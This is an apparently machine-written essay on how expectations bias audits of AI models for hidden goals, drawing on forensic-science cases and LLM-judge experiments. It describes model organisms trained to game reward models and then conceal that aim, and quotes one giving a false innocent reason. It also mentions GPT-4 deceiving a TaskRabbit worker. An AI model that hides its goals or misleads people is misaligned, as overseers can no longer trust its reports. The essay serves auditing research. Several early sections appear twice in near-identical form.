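# Protecting AI audits from contextual bias introduced by LLM-based analysis tools

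## What is an audit for hidden goals, and where can expectations enter it?

An audit for hidden goals investigates whether an AI model pursues an aim it does not disclose. The people who run these audits usually start with some idea of what they will find, and so do the language models that now do much of the searching and grading for them. These expectations can change what both report. Researchers have studied the same problem in human forensic examiners for two decades.

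### Models, activations and hidden goals

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what comes next. Developers don't write its rules by hand. They run a large body of text, the training data, through an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the weights, to improve the predictions. Further training turns the model into an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude. As the finished model processes text, it computes more numbers at every step, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Activations carry information that may never appear in the output, but people can't interpret them in raw form.

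People cannot grade millions of answers, so for one of the later rounds of training, developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgement. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, so the assistant may learn behaviour that the reward model wrongly rewards. If the assistant also gives some innocent reason when a user asks about that behaviour, it has a hidden goal, which is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked. An alignment audit looks for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours in a particular model, the target model.

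An auditor learns very little by simply asking the target model about its behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 test models, by planting one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, a secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations disclosed it on about 9% of test questions, so their denials were weak evidence that they lacked it. Models that had learned it from documents describing it disclosed it on about 51%. The researchers then trained the models to conceal the behaviour, and the more effective of their two training methods reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

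### The 2025 auditing game

The best worked example is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one group trained a model with a known flaw behind a strict information barrier, and four teams of researchers tried to find it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

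The trainers planted the flaw in three stages. First, they invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette. They generated many blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented these errors as fact, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the five they had held back. The only link among the 52 behaviors was the documents' claim that reward models favor them, so the trainers concluded that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The model freely gave this aim as its reason when asked, until the trainers taught it not to in the last stage.

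A later replication shows the effect of that last stage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their model habitually gave probabilities twice, for example as 3.5% and again as odds of 1:28. When a user asked why, its answer before concealment training was that the habit came from a bias in the reward models. After that training, its answer was that this is "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

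The four teams in the original game knew that something was wrong with the model but nothing about its training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of the training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages through an API and read the replies. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 habits and had to explain its root cause and list the other habits with the same cause.

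The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, and the model's continuation sometimes named reward models. Some teams used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into "features", each of which tends to be active for a recognisable topic.

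Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. A team with these documents could read the full list of errors, or ask the model for everything it knew about errors in reward models, which no team could have known to ask at the start. The team with only API access could not search the training documents, and it failed.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until they found one that pointed to the documents. Anthropic's researchers later found the documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence as the query, because the sentence and the documents are both about unwanted behaviour in AI systems. Before running that search,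 they had been astonished, since the method seemed to have pulled hidden knowledge out of the model. The features did reveal more than search in a harder case. A search for text resembling a chocolate omelette recipe returns only recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors.

I would not draw strong conclusions from the fourth team's failure, and Anthropic also advises against drawing them from four teams and one model.

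## What is an audit for hidden goals, and where can expectations enter it?

An audit for hidden goals is an investigation into whether an AI model pursues an aim it does not disclose. Auditors, and the language models that now do much of their searching and grading, usually start with some idea of what they will find, and that idea can change what they report. Researchers have studied the same problem in human forensic examiners for two decades.

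### Models, activations and hidden goals

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on a very large body of text, called the training data. Further training turns the model into an assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude. As the finished model processes text, it computes more numbers, called activations, at every step. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers that sit between the words going in and the words coming out. Activations carry information that may never appear in the output, but people can do little with them in raw form.

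People cannot grade millions of answers, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgement. In one of the later rounds of training, they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, so the assistant may learn to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. If it also gives an innocent reason when a user asks about this behaviour, it has a hidden goal, which is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked. An alignment audit looks for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours in a particular model, the target model.

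An auditor learns very little by asking the target model about its hidden goals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations disclosed it on about 9% of test questions, so a denial from one of them was weak evidence that it lacked the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it disclosed it on about 51%. After the researchers trained the models to conceal the behaviour, using the more effective of two methods, these rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

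### The 2025 auditing game

The best worked example is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025 and described that year in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One group, working behind a strict information barrier, trained a model with a known flaw, and four teams of researchers tried to find it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

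The trainers planted the flaw in three stages. First, they invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that said reward models really make these errors. Second, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the five they had held back. The only connection among the 52 habits is the documents' claim that reward models like them, so the trainers concluded that the model had picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Third, they trained the model not to give this aim as its reason, because it had done so quite freely when asked.

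A later replication of the experiment shows what concealment training does. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their model habitually gave probabilities twice, for example as 3.5% and again as odds of 1:28. When a user asked why, the model attributed the habit to a bias in the reward models before concealment training. After the training, it said this was "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

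The four teams in the original game knew that something was wrong with the model but nothing about its training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of the training data, while the fourth had only API access, which let it send the model messages and read the replies. After a period of open investigation, every team received one of the 52 habits and had to explain its root cause and list the other habits with the same cause.

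The auditors chatted with the model and catalogued its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, and the model's continuation sometimes mentioned reward models. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's activations down into "features", each of which tends to be active for a recognisable topic.

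Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. A team could then read the full list in those documents, or ask the model to list all the reward model errors it could, which nobody would have thought to do at the start. The team with only API access failed because it had no documents to search.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model inputs like "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until it found one that led to the documents. Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first, since the method seemed to have pulled hidden knowledge out of the model. Then they searched the training data by meaning, using the same sentence as the query, and found the documents equally well, because both the sentence and the documents are about unwanted behaviour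 in AI systems. The features revealed more than the search in a harder case. A search for text resembling a chocolate omelette recipe returns only recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors.

The fourth team's failure is weak evidence about what API access can achieve. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams. A reader commenting on the forum version of the announcement, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, also doubted that the team matched what professional jailbreakers (specialists in getting models to break their rules) could do. The other three teams' success is also weaker evidence than it appears. One of the researchers explained in the same discussion that the planted documents, which imitated blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts,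 stated the flaw outright, and that this plausibly helped every technique the teams used. If a flaw arises by accident, there may be no documents that describe it.

### The tools

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but a language model can replay it repeatedly from the same starting point. An auditing agent is a language model that runs all or part of an audit, choosing tests and writing a report. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three: an investigator that works much as the human teams did, an agent that builds tests for a specified behaviour, and an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The investigator solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs on its own and in 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many runs. Anthropic has also released Petri (October 2025) and Bloom (December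 2025), open-source tools that automate audits and behavioural tests.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or classifies transcripts or reports. It replaces the person who would otherwise read thousands of conversations.

An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Some explainers, called activation oracles, answer a user's question about the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used one to extract a secret word from a model that gives hints about the word but never states it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. Anthropic found that an auditing agent without access to the training data won the 2025 game between 12% and 15% of the time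 with NLAs, and under 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. So an auditor can succeed without the training data, though most such attempts still fail.

A sparse autoencoder's features come without names, so someone has to read the texts on which each feature is most active and decide what it stands for. Another language model often does this labeling automatically.

### From the brief to the review

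Contextual information is any information an examiner has about a case beyond the item being examined. Contextual bias occurs when this information changes the examiner's judgement of the item even though it should not. The examiner may be a person or a language model. An expectation can enter an audit in at least seven places: the brief, the choice of prompts, the question put to a tool, the tool's own training, the grading rubric, the summary and the review.

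Expectations can enter an audit through its brief. The four teams knew that their model had a flaw, which was true because it had been built with one. In a real audit the model may have no flaw, so a brief in the same words would presuppose the answer. When an auditing agent does the work, the brief is a prompt, and whoever writes it may know or suspect too much. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) raises this problem for tests on model organisms. A researcher who knows that a test model sabotages the training of its successor may unintentionally write instructions that nudge the agent towards that idea. Marks argues that almost all of the work in an audit is forming the right hypothesis, and that checking it is then fairly easy, so even a slight nudge gives away most of the solution. In a benchmark, this inflates the score. In a real audit, the hint may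 be wrong, and Anthropic's investigator already tends to fixate on early hypotheses.

Expectations can also enter through the choice of prompts. The fastest team's prompt assumed "concerning behaviors", which was a sensible way to decide where to look because the documents it led to could be sufficient evidence on their own. A loaded prompt becomes a problem when the model's reply is itself the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a well-known case. The report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the TaskRabbit website, and then deceived the worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, became a standard example of AI deception. But the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and because the prompts are not public, nobody outside can tell what other hints the model received. Auditing agents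 can also pass on hints. Some tools in AuditBench let the agent send a suggestion to a second model, which then writes a batch of prompts based on it.

Expectations can also enter through the questions an auditor asks an activation oracle, which answers whatever it is asked. "Is this a positive sentiment?" allows either answer, but asking what the model is hiding presupposes that it is hiding something. For each of their secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand, chose between them on a separate set of prompts, and reported results for the better one. This is a fair way to measure what the tool can do when the secret is known. In a real audit, the auditor has no known answer to help choose between two wordings, and will probably keep the one whose answer seems to make sense.

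Some expectations are built into a tool before the audit begins. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the makers of the sparse autoencoder in the 2025 game had trained it on the documents that described the planted errors, so it was unusually well prepared to find this flaw. In their replication, they used a standard sparse autoencoder without that advantage and still found a feature that was active when the model exploited reward-model errors. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds to chemistry terms and to general writing about machine learning. Someone looking for reward-model errors would readily label the feature that way, and would be partly right. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained their NLAs on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and the style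 of those summaries persisted through all the later training. NLAs also confabulate, producing plausible statements that their input does not support. For example, one description of a couplet about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text.

Next, a person or a model grades the results. A rubric can openly build in the conclusion. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of models that cheat at chess because its definition of a hack included merely unexpected moves, on the reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a bad move would count as a hack. LLM judges also receive notes along with the rubric, and Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that a single false note from a supposed expert can overturn up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In AuditBench, the grading model is given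 the true answer and looks for a match among up to ten guesses, which may lead it to read a vague guess generously.

Expectations can also enter when someone condenses an audit's hundreds of transcripts into a few pages, because whoever writes the summary decides what was typical. The researchers who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s remembered that the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but they did not work out how often such a pair of signs would come up by chance. Anthropic reads NLA descriptions for recurring themes and gives less weight to any single claim. This is sound practice because the details are often wrong, but someone still has to judge what counts as a theme.

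The review is the last place where expectations can enter. A reviewer normally reads the report first and so knows its conclusion before seeing any evidence. This did little harm in the auditing game, because the people who graded the reports also knew the true answer. In a real audit nobody knows the true answer, and the reviewer's agreement may be most of the evidence an outsider has.

### Dishonesty, social bias and random error

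Expectations can bias an audit without anyone cheating. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues suspect something similar in research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Most people in that field are sincerely worried about powerful AI, which makes it easy to read too much into a transcript. A developer auditing a model it hopes to release has a reason to read too little into one, and may do so just as sincerely.

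Contextual bias is also distinct from social bias, the tendency of a model's outputs to treat people differently by, say, sex or ethnicity. Social bias is a fault in the target model, and an audit might go looking for it. Contextual bias is a fault in the audit. (To add to the confusion, the researchers behind the 2025 game call their 52 invented errors "biases" as well.)

Random error is harder to distinguish from bias in practice, because language models often give different answers to the same input. A judge may pass a transcript once and fail it the next time without having been influenced. Brown and colleagues separate random error from bias by having the judge grade each item three times without the misleading note and three times with it, then comparing the majority verdicts. Random error goes in both directions, so pooling more runs reduces it. But an expectation in the brief pushes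 every run the same way, so an auditor who pools a hundred runs from one slanted brief gets a more consistent answer that is still biased.

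## What does case information do to forensic examiners?

Forensic examiners sometimes reach a different conclusion about the same fingerprint or DNA sample when they know other details of the case. The US Justice Department's detailed account of one famous error shows how an expectation can change what an examiner sees.

### The Mayfield misidentification

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. An FBI unit chief later rated the quality of one print at 2 or 3 out of 10.

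An FBI examiner named Green marked seven points on this print where a ridge ends or splits in two. He then ran a computer search for similar arrangements among millions of stored prints. The search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Green compared the prints side by side and concluded that Mayfield had left the Madrid print. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, checked the match and agreed. So did Wieners, a chief of the fingerprint unit.

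The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) dates the identification to 19 March. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Agents found nothing that tied him to the Madrid bombings. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in its identification, without having asked the Spanish police for their reasons.

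Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, a person whose testimony a court wants to secure. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, examined the print and agreed with the FBI on 19 May. That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield after 14 days in custody, by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's count. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

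Nobody at the FBI caught the error. It came out because another police force had doubts and then found the right man, Daoud. Investigators of a misidentification often don't know who actually left the print, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General had Daoud's prints. Its inspectors could therefore check whether each feature Green had relied on was present on the finger that made the print.

Ten of the points matched points on both men's fingers, in about the same arrangement. The inspectors knew of no earlier case with more than eight or nine. The resemblance was partly bad luck and partly the result of having a computer search a huge database for the most similar prints. This real resemblance was the first cause of the error, and expectation contributed afterwards.

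Green's seven original points are the best record of how he read the Madrid print before he saw Mayfield's. After seeing it, he changed five of the seven, turning endings into splits or splits into endings and moving one point by a ridge. Every change brought his reading of the Madrid print closer to Mayfield's, but four of the five original readings had been correct. He also marked five more points, all in blurred or ambiguous places, that do not exist on Daoud's finger. That took his total from 10 to 15. FBI rules required a supervisor's written approval for any identification on fewer than 12 points, so without those five points he would have needed approval. However, the supervisor would probably have been Wieners, who agreed with the match.

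The inspectors called this circular reasoning because the examiner uses the suspect's print to decide what the evidence shows, and then counts the evidence as matching the suspect. Green told them that he routinely ignored his original marking once he began comparing. No rule forbade this or required him to write down what he had seen first. With only a partial record, an examiner may honestly lose track of which features he saw in the evidence and which the suspect's print suggested to him.

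Green and Wieners also relied on much smaller details, such as pores and tiny dots between ridges. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appear on a rolled print from Mayfield's military service but not on a flat print of the same finger taken the same day. None of these small details matched Daoud. Elsewhere in the print, when similar details did not fit Mayfield, the examiners apparently attributed the mismatch to distortion. Under Interpol's fingerprint guidance, examiners who find a similarity in a blurred area should ask whether they would also have counted a difference there.

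### Which information did the damage?

The evidence only partly supports the common account of the Mayfield case as one of prejudice. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the identification. Their records included his name, his arrest record and the fact that a military installation had fingerprinted him. The circular reasoning began with his fingerprint, which an examiner must eventually look at to do the job.

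In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist who has run many of the experiments in this field, distinguishes these sources of bias. He argues that reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint, can lead an examiner to reason backwards from the suspect to the evidence. Contextual information, such as a criminal record, is a separate danger, he says, because the examiner does not need it. A laboratory can therefore withhold a criminal record altogether, but it can only delay showing the suspect's print.

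Mayfield's background mattered later, because by the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners had heard about his religion and his terrorist client. Wieners admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have re-examined the print more sceptically. The inspectors concluded that these facts probably helped to prolong the error, though they gave more weight to the resemblance between the prints and to the laboratory's faith in its own examiners.

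Several members of an international panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI had convened blamed the pressure of a terrorism case. The inspectors disagreed, pointing out that Green had searched for matches to seven other prints from Madrid under the same pressure and had identified nobody.

Several panellists also thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the checks by Massey and Wieners. Wieners said it had biased him. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes. The inspectors found too little evidence to blame the checking procedure, mainly because Moses, who had no colleagues at the FBI to please, reached the same answer. This is the least convincing part of their analysis, because Moses knew what the FBI had concluded even though he was independent of it. He later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His agreement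 is good evidence that the error did not depend on deference to colleagues, but it does not show what an examiner who had never heard the FBI's conclusion would have made of the print.

### Experiments on fingerprints, DNA and hard disks

A single case cannot show what the examiners would have concluded without the case information. To find that out, researchers have to show experts the same evidence with and without that information.

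Dror first tested this with the Mayfield case. PBS's *Can unconscious bias undermine fingerprint analysis* recounts that he asked five fingerprint experts to examine what they believed were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched. Each expert was actually looking at prints from one of their own past cases. Three reversed their earlier decision, one called the prints inconclusive, and one stood by the original judgement. The design is clever because it changes only the story and keeps the examiner and the prints the same. But five experts is a very small sample, and being told that a match is a notorious mistake is a much stronger hint than most examiners ever get.

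A second experiment used more ordinary hints. Dror and the fingerprint examiner David Charlton gave each of six experts eight of their own past comparisons. Half came with case information, such as that the suspect had confessed (which suggests a match) or had a verified alibi (which suggests no match). Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, which is the result most later papers quote.

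That percentage is four judgements out of 24, and examiners also change some of their judgements without being given any case information. When the FBI gave examiners the same prints again after about seven months, without case information, they changed roughly one in ten of their earlier identifications and exclusions. If every judgement had a 10% chance of changing without contextual information, four or more out of 24 would change about one time in five. So it is hard to tell from this experiment alone whether the changes came from contextual bias or random error.

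The best-known DNA study has a different weakness. Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian took a mixture of several people's DNA from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and testified against the others, and they had concluded that one of those men could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian sent the same data to 17 other analysts without that information. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while twelve excluded the man and four called the data inconclusive.

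The result is striking, but the study did not randomly assign case information to analysts. The original analysts knew about the case, but they also worked in a different laboratory, under different rules, from the 17. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, though none of them had the case information. The study is strong evidence that interpreting a DNA mixture takes judgement, and weaker evidence that the plea bargain changed anyone's interpretation.

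Nina Sunde and Dror ran a larger experiment on digital forensic examiners, who search computers for evidence. Bastian writes in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that it was published in May 2021 and was the first of its kind. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, 53 examiners from eight countries searched the same copy of an ordinary work computer in a case about leaked confidential information. One group learned nothing more about the case. Each of the other three also received information that strongly suggested guilt (the suspect had confessed), weakly suggested guilt (the suspect had taken the workers' side in a wage dispute) or suggested innocence.

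The researchers counted how many of 11 selected traces, such as emails, documents and chats, each examiner noticed. Nobody found all 11, and about a quarter found four or fewer. Examiners who had heard the innocent story found the fewest. Those who had heard about the wage dispute found significantly more, but those who had heard about a confession found hardly more than those who had heard nothing.

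That last result fits poorly with a simple theory in which more suspicion leads to more findings. Perhaps a confession makes a thorough search seem less necessary. Each group had only about 13 people, so chance could also have affected the order of the groups. Examiners given the same story also did not agree well with each other. The best group scored 0.51 on a measure of agreement where anything below 0.667 counts as inadequate.

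Still, this experiment most resembles an audit for hidden goals, because Sunde and Dror's examiners had to decide where to look and when to stop, while the fingerprint and DNA experts judged an item they were given. An examiner who expects innocence may stop early, and someone reading the report cannot tell what evidence the examiner missed.

### What the systematic review establishes

The most commonly cited figure for the whole field, 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, comes from *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2020), a review that first appeared in 2019. Cooper and Meterko, researchers at the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, searched three databases and the reference lists of the papers they found. They judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to be useful.

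The evidence behind this total is uneven. Eleven of the studies concern fingerprints, and each of the other 13 disciplines has one to three. In 22 of the studies, the participants were working examiners, trainees, or a mix of examiners and students. The rest mostly tested university students or members of the public. Only nine of the studies on examiners and trainees tested the effect of learning about the suspect or the crime. Four tested how the comparison samples were presented, and four tested knowledge of an earlier examiner's conclusion.

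Cooper and Meterko conclude that forensic examiners are susceptible to several kinds of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The review supports that conclusion and makes it hard to attribute the findings to one unusual discipline or research group. But a count of studies does not show how large the effect is, how often it occurs in ordinary casework or how often it leads to a wrong answer. It also does not show that all 29 studies demonstrated bias, though some later authors have cited the total as if it did.

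### Ambiguous evidence

Case information tends to influence examiners more when the evidence is unclear. Stewart and Kukucka list three examples. Such information swayed examiners more on difficult fingerprints than easy ones, more on distorted or incomplete bite marks than pristine ones, and more on inconclusive lie-detector charts than conclusive ones.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation in which people weigh the evidence against what they already believe, so they rely more on their beliefs when the evidence is weak. Almost nothing an examiner hears about a suspect should therefore change their judgment of a full, clean fingerprint.

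The Mayfield print fits this pattern closely. Green's five imaginary points lay where the print was blurred, and most of his changes concerned whether a ridge ended or split, which is hard to tell in a poor print. The pattern also limits how far the experiments apply to everyday work. If a laboratory's cases are mostly easy, contextual bias will rarely change a conclusion, even if it has a large effect in experiments that use hard cases.

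It also suggests that an AI audit is most exposed to bias when the evidence is ambiguous. A transcript in which a model states its hidden goal outright is like the clean print, and almost any reader would classify it correctly. The reader's expectations can have much more influence on how they interpret a slightly evasive answer, or a description of activations that may be partly confabulated.

### How large is the effect?

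Critics of this research mostly accept that context can influence examiners, but they dispute how much it matters and whether laboratories should reorganise their work because of it.

The easiest objection is that the samples are small, since the two fingerprint experiments had five and six participants. Larger experiments tend to test ordinary people rather than examiners. Stewart and Kukucka, for example, asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a robber with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned fact about his past. Participants most often picked the candidate with a record of similar crimes, but the effect of these facts on how similar the faces looked was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 21 participants passed a memory check on the details, so many of the others may barely have taken in the facts meant to bias them.

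A related worry is that the experiments are artificial. Volunteers know that nobody will go to prison because of a wrong answer, and may take a hint more readily than examiners who have to defend their results in court. Using prints from real cases solves part of this problem, but the consequences are still missing. Real casework may also be worse than the experiments in some ways. Dror cites research in which fingerprint examiners received information about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

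Low error rates measured without contextual information don't show how accurate examiners remain when they have it. In a test of 169 fingerprint examiners that the FBI published in 2011, the examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in only about 0.1% of the comparisons where they could have done so, and missed true matches in about 7.5% of cases. The participants were given no stories about suspects, so the low rate of false matches doesn't show whether such stories regularly mislead examiners.

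Researchers writing in the Open University's *CSI* agree that context can influence examiners, but argue that bias does not have to lead to error and that it is premature to remove context from forensic work. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short clips in the style of security footage, followed by a face, and asked whether it was the same person. When the face did match, telling participants so made them more accurate, faster and more confident. Examiners who receive mostly true hints will probably give more correct answers.

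A court wants to know what the fingerprint adds to the other evidence. If an examiner reports a match partly because the suspect confessed, and the jury then hears about both the confession and the match, the confession counts twice. This argument seems right for a comparison of two prints, but it is less clear whether it holds in disciplines where examiners disagree about which information the task requires.

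In 2021 Dror and colleagues gave 133 forensic pathologists one of two versions of a case in which a young child had died. The medical findings were the same in both, but in the first version the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and in the second the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Those given the first version were more likely to rule the death a homicide. Many pathologists objected angrily to the study, and some demanded that the journal retract the paper, which it did not do.

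The critics made good points. The experiment changed the child's race and the caregiver together, so nobody can tell which one affected the answers. And a pathologist deciding between accident and homicide normally considers the circumstances of a death, so who was looking after the child may be proper evidence. Dror treats the use of this information as a bias from past experience. In his view, a pathologist who has seen more homicides by boyfriends may decide the present case on the caregiver alone. Both descriptions can be true of the same pathologist. The disagreement is about what the pathologist's job is, so more data on how pathologists behave would not settle it.

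Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the effect in real casework. Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2021) observed that earlier discussion had been qualitative, and they built a mathematical model of how an examiner's bias can pass through the legal system to the verdict. Such a model shows that a bias early in a case can affect the outcome, but not how large the effect is in practice. The experiments support a narrower claim, that irrelevant information can sway competent examiners when the evidence is ambiguous. This is enough to justify easy precautions in difficult cases, but it is a weaker argument for burdensome ones in every case.

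### What examiners believe about themselves

Examiners could in principle deal with this by being careful, and most think they already do. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 403 experienced examiners from 21 countries, who generally regarded their own judgements as nearly infallible. Most believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Many accepted that bias affects other disciplines but not their own, or other examiners but not themselves.

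At least some of the examiners who think the problem lies with others must be wrong, though a survey of beliefs cannot show which ones. There is no sign in the experiments that experience protects examiners from bias. Dror argues that experience can even increase bias, because experts have firmer expectations about how a case will turn out. He also rejects willpower as a remedy, citing psychological research in which people who tried to suppress a thought became more influenced by it.

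The Mayfield case shows why intending to be objective is not enough to prevent bias. Green does not seem to have decided to favour the match. The extra points presumably looked real to him, so resolving to be objective would not have helped him identify which five to remove. He could have learned a good deal by going back to his seven original points.

Training can persuade examiners that case information biases them, which seems worth doing when so many believe it doesn't, but training cannot make them forget a confession or identify afterwards which of their impressions came from it. A laboratory can withhold the confession from the examiner. When the examiner needs the information, as with a suspect's print, the laboratory can have them write down what they see before they receive it. The Justice Department's inspectors recommended that the FBI adopt this practice, along with blind checks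 by a second examiner.

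## Do LLM auditors and judges find what they are told to expect?

They often do. In controlled experiments, language models judging identical material changed their verdicts when researchers changed the named author, an earlier verdict or the stated purpose of the task. But some models changed their verdicts in the opposite direction to the hint, and in the newest models the named author has only a small effect on average.

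### How a hint reaches the verdict

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it. An LLM judge produces its verdict this way, so anything in the rubric, the transcript or the accompanying notes can make a given verdict more or less likely. The model has no separate channel for information that should not count, so an instruction to ignore a note adds to the text but leaves the note in it.

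*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which telling GPT-4.1 about an earlier low score changed the score it gave. The model graded a piece of creative writing out of 5, and the researchers measured the probability of each possible first digit of the score. Without a note, a 5 had a probability of about 93% and a 4 about 7%. When they added a note that the text was a revision with a low earlier score, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made hardly any difference. The researchers chose this text because it showed a strong effect, and two of the three Llama models they also tested showed almost no change.

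### The same code with a different introduction

Reviewing code for security flaws is much like auditing, because the reviewer has to decide whether something that looks normal hides a fault. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a known flaw and 435 harmless counterparts, and varied only the introduction to the code. One pair of introductions attributed the code to either a senior security engineer or a newly hired graduate. Another pair stressed either the benefit of clearing safe code or the damage from missing a flaw. A third pair gave the result of an earlier automated check, either "safe" or "vulnerable".

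For four of the models, the table shows how many percentage points higher the rates of caught flaws and false alarms were with the alarming introduction than with the reassuring one. Each cell lists the difference for caught flaws first.

| Model | Junior or senior author | Damage or benefit | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |
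| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |

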